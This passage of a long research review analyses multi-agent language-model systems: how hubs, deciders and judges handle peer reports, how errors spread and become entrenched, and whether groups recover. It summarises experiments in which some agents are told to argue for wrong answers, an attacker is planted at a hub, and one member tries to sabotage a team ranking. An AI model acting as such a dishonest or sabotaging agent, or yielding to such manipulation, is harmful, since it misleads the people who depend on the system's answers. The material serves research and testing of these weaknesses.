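The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures, not reported in it. The calculation relies on there being only two possible verdicts. If a peer is right with probability q, agrees with the hub with probability g, and the hub is wrong with probability e, then both are wrong with probability (g − q + e)/2. Dividing this by e gives the share of the hub's errors that the peer also made.

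| Hub | Other branch | Hub accuracy | Agreement with own model | Agreement with other model | Hub errors shared by own model | Hub errors shared by other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 67% | 33% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 75% | 70% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 69% | 44% |

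When the GPT-3.5 hub was wrong, two thirds of the verdicts it had received from GPT-4o agents were right. The hub often kept or adopted a wrong answer despite having received the correct one with a justification. This supports the claim that a weak decider fails to make use of good reports.

The word "cap" overstates the hub's effect, though. The group with the GPT-3.5 hub scored 0.77 on these claims, higher than GPT-3.5 alone (0.64) or GPT-4o alone (0.70). The other agents raised accuracy well above what the weak hub achieved alone, but the group with a GPT-4o hub was more accurate still.

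The gap between strong and weak hubs is also small, at 5 points for the GPT models and 4 for the Llama models, and it is uncertain. Han and colleagues report only that their standard errors are below 0.09, and sampling 448 claims would by itself give each score a standard error of about 0.02. Groups made up entirely of GPT-3.5 agents scored 0.80 in the star and 0.75 in the hierarchy, so changing the structure made as much difference as changing the hub's model.

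Swapping the models also changed the number of GPT-4o agents in the group, as well as the hub's model. One branch always shares the hub's model, so if the branches are equal in size, the group with the GPT-4o hub had four GPT-4o agents and the other group had three. A cleaner test would keep the six peripheral agents the same and change only the hub.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an orchestrator, a deciding hub that also splits the task into parts and assigns them to sub-agents. The sub-agents searched the web, ran code or read files, and communicated only with the orchestrator. On GAIA, a set of questions that require such tools, stronger sub-agents barely improved the score of an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned step by step. It scored 23.0% with sub-agents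 of either 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the same orchestrator scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. A larger orchestrator brought only moderate gains, and none in some combinations. For example, when every agent used reasoning and the sub-agents had 8 billion parameters, the 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 21.2% and the 8-billion one scored 24.8%. Performance in this system therefore depended more on whether the hub reasoned before delegating than on its size.

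An orchestrator can fail in more ways than a hub that only weighs verdicts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that an orchestrator's sub-agents generally cannot see the whole task, so they cannot notice a bad plan. But the orchestrator also depends on the results they return. In a web-browsing task, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator in all three model families it tested. A hub can sometimes recognize a bad argument about a claim it has read itself, but it can hardly replace a web page that a sub-agent failed to find.

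### Does a hub favour its own model?

In every mixed group, the hub agreed more often with peers that ran on the same model as it did. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards reasoning similar to the hub's own. Differences in accuracy cannot fully explain the pattern, because the GPT-3.5 hub agreed more with the GPT-3.5 branch even though the GPT-4o branch was more accurate (0.77 against 0.73).

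However, two copies of one model would often reach the same verdict without reading each other's output. Because of the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured, a hub that ignored all its reports would show the same pattern. Recording the hub's verdict before it reads any reports would separate the two explanations.

Another way to separate them is to fix the answer that some peers argue for, as *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) did. A representative agent read one report from each of five peers and gave the final answer. The experimenters told some peers to argue for a particular wrong option, which was the same whichever model the peers ran on, so any difference between models must come from how they argued.

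With three such opponents, a Qwen2.5-14B representative scored 31.3% on difficult exam questions when the opponents ran on its own model, and 35.1% when they ran on GPT-4o, the more capable model. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, a Gemma 3 representative with 12 billion parameters scored 76.3% against opponents running on its own model and 85.6% against GPT-4o opponents. But when the Qwen representative had to choose a software tool, it scored slightly lower against GPT-4o opponents (56.1%) than against Qwen ones (58.7%). Representatives therefore favoured their own model in some tasks but not all.

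### Groups without a decider

One remedy for a weak decider is to have no decider. Han and colleagues also arranged seven agents in rings, where each agent had two to five neighbours, and in a complete network. Each agent applied the pooling rule to itself for up to ten rounds. The group's answer was the unanimous one, or the majority's if the agents never all agreed.

| Structure, α = 0.75 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
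|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ring, 2 neighbours | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Complete network | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The complete network scored 3 points higher than the star with the two stronger models and 2 points lower with GPT-3.5. Given the unexplained variation in the star's results, these differences are too small to show that either structure is better. The star needed only one round, whereas GPT-4o agents took an average of 3.4 rounds to agree in the complete network and 5.1 in the sparsest ring.

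In complete networks that mixed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents, groups with a GPT-4o majority were consistently more accurate. A weak agent in such a group has only one of seven votes, whereas a weak hub decides the final answer. But this test used only 50 of the claims, and the approach depends on most agents being competent.

Confident errors also occurred without a hub. In a complete network, four of the seven agents correctly rejected the claim that spiders in danger run towards people for protection, each with a confidence near 0.6. Three rounds later, after an explanation about spiders seeking the nearest cover had spread through the group, all seven called the claim true, with confidences between 0.71 and 0.80.

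The pooling rule alone cannot have caused this reversal. Given the seven first verdicts, the rule keeps all four correct agents at "false" whatever the self-weight, because each receives slightly more confidence for "false" than for "true". The written arguments must have changed the agents' verdicts, so adjusting the weights in the rule would not have been enough to protect the group from a plausible story.

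### Deciders that give in to bad reports

Unlike the weak hubs above, which disregarded correct reports, the representatives that Ko and colleagues tested accepted incorrect ones. The first two columns of figures are for a GPT-4o representative with GPT-4o peers on exam questions with ten options. The last column is for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, facing GPT-4o opponents on BBQ questions about race or ethnicity. The text of these questions doesn't give enough information to settle the answer, so "unknown" is correct.

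| Opponents among the five peers | GPT-4o, social science | GPT-4o, science and engineering | o4-mini, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 53.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 51.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 47.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 41.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 29.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 19.5% | 27.8% |

Five honest peers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2 points on the social science questions, from 72.8% alone, and by 7 points on the science and engineering questions, from 46.8% alone. Five dishonest peers lowered it by 31 and 27 points. The sharpest losses begin when dishonest peers become a majority. The reasoning model o4-mini was more robust on the BBQ questions whose answer is in the text, but its accuracy still fell from 99.5% to 71.7%.

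One BBQ question describes a fight outside a bar that began when a man threw a bottle at the bartender, and asks who started it. Three of five peers answered that nobody could tell. A Qwen representative agreed, giving as a reason that most of the peers had answered that way.

The representative still did better than a majority vote would have. With three opponents all defending the same wrong option, a vote among the five peers would be wrong every time, but the GPT-4o representative was right on 66.0% of the social science questions. A decider that can judge arguments is therefore useful when the majority shares an error, which can happen even when no agent is dishonest. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) studies how to combine answers in such cases so that a correct answer held by a minority can be recovered.

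A Qwen2.5-7B representative was less accurate when its opponents were more capable. At judging whether a request needs an external tool, it scored 46.4% against three opponents running on the same model and 28.0% against three running on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. On exam questions, the scores were 29.9% and 22.6%. Whether stronger agents help a weak decider therefore depends on whether their advice is honest, as well as on how readily the decider accepts it.

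Longer arguments had a more limited effect than Ko and colleagues' summary suggests. In their experiment, one opponent wrote anything from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the other four peers kept to one sentence. On BBQ questions about race or ethnicity with a clear answer in the text, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B representative fell from 91.4% to 81.2%. On exam questions, it fell by less than 2 points in every subject group. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so length alone may not explain these drops.

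The instructions probably made the problem worse. Ko and colleagues told the representative to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice. Han and colleagues told their hub to avoid following the majority and to reason on the merits. Each prompt encourages the fault that the experiment found. How much a decider yields to other agents may depend partly on the prompt's wording, but neither group varied the wording to test this.

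### Judges that choose between finished answers

Some deciders only choose among the answers they receive. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) notes that a group with such a decider can produce the right answer and still report a wrong one. This can happen because the judge fails to recognise the right answer, or because the selection rule makes poor use of the judge's evaluation.

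In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on problems that require turning a written description into a mathematical optimisation model. One team of agents ran on GPT-4o and another on DeepSeek-V3. In two versions, a judge picked one of the two finished solutions. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself in the first version and GenPRM, a model trained to assess such solutions, in the second. In a third version, the teams had no judge and revised their solutions after reading each other's.

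| Problem set | GPT-4o team | DeepSeek team | DeepSeek judge | GenPRM judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-Principled | 32.0% | 63.0% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| IndustryOR | 60.0% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| ComplexLP | 79.3% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

On the first two sets, always taking the DeepSeek team's answer would have been more accurate than using either judge. On ComplexLP, where the teams were about equally good, the judges matched or slightly beat the better one. A judge seems most likely to reduce accuracy when one source is clearly better, because it may discard a right answer whenever it picks the weaker source.

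The judges' skill shows most directly in the cases where exactly one team was right, which made up 30% of OPT-Principled. Out of every 30 such cases, the DeepSeek team was right in 24 and the GPT-4o team in 6. The DeepSeek judge picked the right answer in 16, about as often as a coin toss would, and GenPRM did so in 23. Even if judges favour their own model elsewhere, that did not help the DeepSeek judge here. Of the 14 right answers it rejected, at least 8 came from its own model.

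Two details weaken the comparison. Lin and colleagues report scores of 32.0% and 63.0% for the two teams on OPT-Principled, but the breakdown of cases implies 42% and 60%. At 60%, the DeepSeek team would be only a point ahead of GenPRM. Debate also had an advantage over the judges, because the teams could write new solutions. Debate beat GenPRM by 11 points, 8 of which came from problems that both teams had first got wrong. The judges might have done better if they could have sent solutions back for revision.

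### Weighing the two faults

Making a decider less likely to ignore good reports tends to make it more likely to yield to bad ones, and vice versa. For example, giving more weight to the decider's own judgment would protect a competent representative from a dishonest majority, but it would also let a mistaken hub overrule five correct peers.

Which fault costs more depends on how good the decider is. Let c be the probability that it is right before reading the reports, f the share of its wrong verdicts that the reports correct, and b the share of its right verdicts that they spoil. Reading helps if

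(1 − c)·f > c·b.

A decider that is right 60% of the time gains when f, the share of its wrong verdicts that the reports correct, is more than 1.5 times b, the share of its right verdicts that they spoil. One that is right 90% of the time needs f to be more than 9 times b, so if the reports spoil 5% of its right verdicts, they must correct more than 45% of its wrong ones. Peers can therefore help a weak decider a great deal even when their reports are only moderately reliable, but a strong decider should change its mind only on evidence that it can check.

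Final accuracy shows only the difference between the two sides of this inequality. To find out which fault their decider has, developers can give it questions with known answers and ask for its answer both before and after it reads the reports. This adds one short response per question.

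## Whether a group recovers from a wrong hub

When a participating hub is wrong, the other agents have several rounds to notice. Optimists expect them to find the flaw in the hub's argument because each round gives them another chance, and expect stronger models to find it more often. Pessimists think discussion will entrench the error, because agents that adopt the hub's answer repeat it, and it soon seems to have many independent supporters.

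### What recovery would look like

A group improves in a given round under the same condition that makes reading reports help a decider. Let r be the share of ordinary agents that are right, f the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer in the next round, and b the share of right agents that abandon it. Then r rises only if it is below f/(f + b), and if f and b stay constant, it settles at that value. Suppose a wrong hub has reduced r to 45%. If f = 0.10 and b = 0.05, r then rises towards 67%, but if the two rates are reversed, it falls towards 33%.

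A group has recovered when its accuracy returns to the level it would have reached without the wrong hub. In Regan and colleagues' experiment, groups with planted wrong hubs instead became less accurate after a brief improvement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also suggests that errors become entrenched. Errors peaked in round two, when agents first responded to each other. Later rounds had fewer new errors, but a larger share of them were failures to correct an earlier mistake.

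Growing agreement does not mean that a group is recovering, either. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed in 1,963 cases, and by round three they all agreed on a wrong answer in 469 of them (23.9%). Software that stops a debate once all agents agree would report those answers without indicating any doubt. *The Cost of Consensus* found that agents running on Qwen2.5-7B agreed more after debating hard maths problems (83.5%) than after revising their answers alone (73.0%), although debate did not make the groups more accurate.

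Some evidence supports the optimists too. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* describes a ring in which each agent read only the output of the agent before it. The probability assigned to the right answer rose above every agent's starting value. But a ring has no hub, so no single agent could keep pressing a wrong answer on everyone.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a group can overturn a wrong initial majority. Agents withhold dissent at a rate c, and they come to believe an answer they have stated at a rate a. Agents that do see dissent reconsider, and on balance they move towards the right answer at a rate γ. The group can overturn the wrong majority only if

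c < γ/(γ + a).

For example, if γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, agents must withhold dissent less than 40% of the time. Applied to a hub, the model suggests that its neighbours do harm when they repeat an answer they doubt, because the agents that read their responses then see one fewer dissenting view.

### Popularity counts in place of a hub

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on a large scale, but without a hub. The agents chose songs, which have no correct answer, and the dominant signal was a popularity count. The results bear on hubs only indirectly, by showing whether agents can recover from an early distortion in a signal they all see.

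The design follows Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had done, and another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first (strong influence). Each of the 168,480 agents acted only once, so any correction had to come from later agents.

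Hashemi and colleagues measured how far a group strayed from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_i·log(p_i/q_i),

where p_i is a song's share of all recommendations when counts are visible and q_i is its share when they are not. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios sound larger than the shifts behind them. If two songs are equally popular without counts, a 60:40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 79:21 split gives 0.18. That is nine times the divergence for about three times the shift.

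The human figures come from the original study, in which people listened to the songs and chose how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the comparison with people as qualitative. The models can be compared with each other more directly because all 13 had the same task. Models without built-in reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

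To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each group's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with independent judgment. Among people, the later half matched independent judgment better in 15 of 16 groups. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some groups and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

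The first 30 agents in each group are the nearest thing to a hub in this experiment. They made up only 4% of the group, but every later agent saw the effect of their choices. The table shows two correlations under strong influence, one between songs' popularity and independent judgment, and the other between the later agents' choices and those of the first 30.

| Population | Reasoning | Capability score | Match with independent judgment | Match with first 30 |
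|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 48 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 35 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 24 | 0.674 | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 21 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 19 | 0.633 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5 nano | yes | 19 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 1 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Copies of one model would like some of the same songs even without influencing each other, so a high match with the first 30 agents does not prove influence. Shared taste may explain much of the match for GPT-5, whose groups stayed close to independent judgment, but it cannot explain the match for Gemma 3 4B, whose groups copied the first agents almost perfectly and bore little resemblance to independent judgment. The lack of self-correction is also less informative for GPT-5 than for Gemma, because GPT-5's groups had little to correct.

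Agents strayed less when they could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. The average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and divergence fell for every model. Groups in Liu and colleagues' study also did better when agents saw other sources besides the most prominent one.

### Right agents that give way

In a debate, unlike in the song experiment, the questions have right answers and agents can explain theirs, which can help a group recover. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether this is enough for recovery in groups of three agents that mixed strong and weak models. Each agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, listed here from strongest to weakest. The groups answered 100 questions from each of three sets, covering everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), exam subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and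 repeated each test five times. Each table cell shows the accuracy of the group's vote before and after two rounds of debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6%, 74.8% | 81.4%, 82.2% | 94.0%, 94.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6%, 72.4% | 82.8%, 80.8% | 93.4%, 93.0% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0%, 58.6% | 61.6%, 57.8% | 87.6%, 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2%, 50.2% | 51.8%, 43.6% | 82.6%, 75.8% |
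| 1 of each | 66.6%, 65.4% | 57.8%, 63.4% | 86.8%, 90.2% |

Replacing one of three Llama agents with a Mistral agent roughly doubled the accuracy lost in debate, for example from 3.8 to 8.2 points on MMLU. Accuracy barely changed in the groups with two or three GPT agents, and most of their differences are within the margin of error. Across ten groups and three question sets, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Mixing models does not always lower accuracy, since the group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

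Accuracy fell because more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the problem was worse in the second round than in the first. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other agents shared it. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a reward for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the switches from right to wrong.

All three agents in these groups read each other, so the weak agent had no special position. At a hub, it would reach more neighbours, many of whom would not see an equally strong dissenter. But all three models are small and dated, and the results for GPT-4o-mini suggest that a better model loses less accuracy.

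Explanations also help wrong answers spread. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identified 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after thinking again and after seeing only its peers' answers, but switched after reading their reasoning. The agent switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 146 cases, from the right answer to a wrong one in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. In a separate test on cases where GPT-4o had proved easy to sway, the model adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the answer was given alone and 87.0% of the time when it came with a wrong argument about the question.

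*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimously wrong peers increased harmful switches much more than unanimously right peers increased helpful ones. In the formula above, agreement on a wrong answer raises b more than agreement on the right answer raises f. Recovery would therefore be hard once the hub's wrong answer has spread through the group.

### Overturning a wrong majority

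Recovery then depends on the few agents that can break with a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) measured how often this happens, using puzzles in which every character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. Most groups had three agents. Each agent first solved the whole puzzle alone. The group then discussed one character at a time, and each agent could revise its verdict after each discussion. A vote on each character gave the final answer.

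With debate, the share of fully solved puzzles rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Some of this gain probably comes from working through the characters one by one, which an agent could also do alone. Wu and colleagues did not compare the groups with agents that revised their answers without reading the other agents' answers.

Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority almost always stayed right. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6% in one of the groups. If these rates applied independently to each round of an ordinary debate, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a 28% chance of still being wrong after three rounds, and Flash-Lite a 90% chance.

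Such reversals were rare, but they had the strongest positive link with the group's final accuracy, and the link grew stronger on harder puzzles. Switching to the right answer directly raises the score, which accounts for some of the link. Still, it indicates that once most agents share an error, the group's accuracy depends on whether these reversals happen.

Weak agents also made poor use of good arguments. On puzzles with eight characters, agents that received high-quality reasoning from GPT-5 mini ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% when it came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The difference probably comes from the agents reading the reasoning rather than from how well GPT-5 mini explained it, since a strong agent's teammates are often weaker than it is, while a weak agent's are often stronger. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that weaker models cannot judge the quality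 of what they read.

This counts against the proposal to surround one large model with small ones, because the small agents, though they cost little, are the least likely to catch the large model's mistakes or to follow another agent that has caught one. The form of the correction also matters. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), an agent that had received a wrong message improved most when the experimenters told it exactly where the error was. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help.

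### Do stronger models resist better?

Several experiments suggest that more capable models take on fewer errors from others. In the song experiment, the rank correlation between capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), when all seven peers gave a wrong answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it 7.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for models with at most 4 billion. On moral questions, which have no agreed answer, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models gave in to unanimous opposition 41.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for less capable ones.

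The large models also responded more to peers who supported the right answer. When two of the seven peers did so, the large models' error rate fell to 4.3%, while the small models' rate hardly changed, at 25.2%. The small models dropped the wrong answer only when it was outnumbered or nearly outnumbered. A small agent next to a wrong hub may therefore reject the hub's answer while no other neighbour gives it, but accept it once most of them do.

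It is less clear whether reasoning itself protects a group, because reasoning models also tend to score higher on capability. In the song experiment, DeepSeek-R1 stayed much closer to independent judgment than DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a similar capability score but did not use reasoning. But Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano with it.

Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped more when they switched reasoning off. Reasoning made agents more likely to believe what they had stated and less likely to reconsider a minority's answer. In the earlier example, doubling *a* from 0.3 to 0.6 would lower the tolerable rate of withheld dissent from 40% to 25%. A smaller gain from discussion doesn't necessarily make the group less accurate, because reasoning agents usually start with more right answers. But their reluctance to reconsider can make them keep a wrong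 answer from a hub as well as a right one.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones. Across 23 open models, unanimously wrong peers made a model abandon its own right answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact. Telling a model to rely more on its own answer made it reject right peers as well as wrong ones. Hashemi and colleagues report that reasoning improved both resistance to wrong peers and openness to right ones on questions that a model could work out, but not on hard science questions or factual recall. A reasoning model should therefore have its best chance of correcting a hub when it can derive the answer itself, and less chance when the hub gets a date wrong, since reasoning gives it little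 to check the date against.

Resistance can also fail suddenly, as o4-mini's did in Ko and colleagues' experiment once dishonest peers were in the majority. There is fairly good evidence that stronger models are slower to adopt a hub's error, but much less evidence that they would abandon the error after it had spread.

### Do larger groups average the error out?

Although independent errors cancel out in a large group, adding agents did not help against the wrong hubs in HiddenBench and Werewolf when attention was narrow, because the new agents' messages went unread. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger group can strengthen a bias even when every agent can interact with every other.

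Flint and colleagues had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Neither word was correct, so "bias" here means a preference for one of them. To study very large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then ran simulations with those probabilities.

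GPT-4o agents had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in 100%. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

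Some amplification would occur even if agents never interacted. If each of 1,001 agents had a 55% chance of choosing a word, a majority vote would favour it more than 99.9% of the time. But a vote could not create a preference that agents lacked or reverse one they had. Those effects came from how agents responded to their memories.

Since the game had neither a hub nor a right answer, it cannot show how group size affects recovery from a hub's error. It does suggest that more copies of a model might outweigh a hub whose error runs against the model's own leanings, but reinforce an error that matches them. Flint and colleagues list scale-free networks and groups of different models among the extensions still to be tested.

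### What a direct test would need

Abedini and colleagues came closest to testing recovery directly. They placed one attacker in groups of six, using six model families, and measured how often the attack had succeeded by round ten. The average success rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 at the edge of a star. The order was the same across model families, although some were far more vulnerable than others. Ten rounds should leave time for recovery, but readers cannot tell from the final rate whether some groups first followed the attacker and later dropped the error.

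The gap can be larger in systems whose central agent manages the others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested two toolkits for building such systems. In LangGraph, an error introduced at the central agent spread to the whole system, while one introduced at a worker reached 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the central agent's error spread about six times as widely as a worker's.

A direct test would use current reasoning models and plant the same wrong answer, with the same supporting argument, at a hub in one version and at the periphery in another. Both versions would use the same network, questions and number of planted agents, and the planted agents would have no vote. The questions would have to be hard enough that an agent working alone is right perhaps 60% to 70% of the time. Some should be problems agents can work out and others should ask for facts they must recall, since reasoning seems to help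 mainly with the first kind.

The experiment would also need two comparison groups: one with no planted error, and one whose agents revise their answers without reading anyone else's. In a further version, the planted hub would stop sending messages after round two. If accuracy then returned to the level of the group without a planted error, the hub's continued messages would have been what prevented recovery. If accuracy stayed low, the other agents would be sustaining the error themselves.

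The experimenters would record every agent's answer in every round to estimate f and b separately and see whether the gap between the hub and periphery versions shrinks or grows. The 100 questions that Regan and colleagues used would be too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60%, a test would need about 350 questions per version, or fewer if it compared the versions question by question.

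## Whether the right agent can be identified and placed at the centre

A group may not recover if its hub is wrong, so developers would do better to choose a good hub at the start. An agent's overall record is not enough to identify one, because the agent that is usually right may be wrong on the question at hand while another agent has the correct answer.

### Why the choice depends on the question

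A short calculation with two invented candidates shows how good the choice has to be. On every question, one candidate has a 65% chance of being right and the other has a 35% chance. Each is the better one on half of the questions, so using the same candidate throughout would give a hub that is right 50% of the time. If the developer picks the better candidate on a share s of the questions, the hub's accuracy is

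0.65s + 0.35(1 − s) = 0.35 + 0.30s.

To reach 0.55, the rough break-even point for hubs in Regan and colleagues' networks, the developer must pick the better candidate about two times in three (s = 0.67).

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, measured how accurate teams of real models would be if a perfect selector chose which member's answer to use on each question. Teams of four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In one version, the experimenters told the team which member had the most expertise on that question. The last column of the table shows the perfect selector's score, which is the share of questions on which at least one member was right.

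| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a perfect selector would beat the best single model by 18.5 points. Part of such a lead is luck, particularly on multiple-choice sets. If four agents guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but nobody could tell in advance which one.

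Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams have more trouble using an expert than identifying one. This fits the results when their teams ranked survival items after an imaginary moon landing. Even when the team knew who the expert was, its ranking error was 82% higher than the expert's, because the other members proposed compromises. Compromising also limited the damage from a member that tried to sabotage the ranking. But on the question sets in the table, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap between the team and the perfect selector in three cases out of five. Identification matters even more with a deciding hub, because the other agents cannot dilute its answer by voting.

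### Agents that choose whom to listen to

Developers could let the agents choose which of them becomes central. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks grow this way while agents answered questions or debated. Each agent had only one of five text snippets about a question, so it had a reason to consult others.

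A network began with four unlinked agents, two of each of two types, and grew for 100 steps. In each step, the software proposed three links. For each link, the sender wrote a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. The receiver either refused or accepted and decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to grant. On average, half of the steps added a new agent. The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, but these settings give about 54 by the end of a run.

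Under preferential attachment, Barabási and Albert's rule for network growth, agents with many links attract more. This can help if the agents that get ahead are also the most capable. Zhang and Krishnamurthy use the term "glass-ceiling effect" for cases where equal or weaker agents become central and keep more capable ones at the edge. The term comes from sociology, where it describes invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of top positions. In the extreme form of the effect, one type of agent almost never appears among the few most influential.

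A type's influence was measured as its outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication. If one of two types sends 60% of all communication and receives 40%, its influence is 1.5 and the other's is 0.67.

| What differed | Types compared | More influential type |
|---|---|---|
| Size or version | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini; Gemini-3.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite; Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B | the larger or newer model |
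| Model family | GPT and Llama; Gemini and Qwen; Grok and Mistral | the proprietary model |
| Role only | Explainer and Verifier; Comprehensive and Selective Analyst; Proponent and Opponent | Explainer, Comprehensive Analyst, Proponent |
| Role, with the weaker model in the favoured role | the same three pairs | the same three roles |

The glass-ceiling effect is clearest in the last row, where Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite agents in the favoured roles generally became more central than Gemini-3.5-Flash agents in the other roles. A few words in a prompt therefore affected centrality more than a considerable difference between models did. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the values, so it gives no effect sizes, but it reports that the gaps varied between tasks and model pairs.

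### How true and false claims spread

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds on 50 questions. All agents now ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash. In each round, the researchers measured the share of agents that answered correctly and the share that hallucinated, meaning they stated something false as fact.

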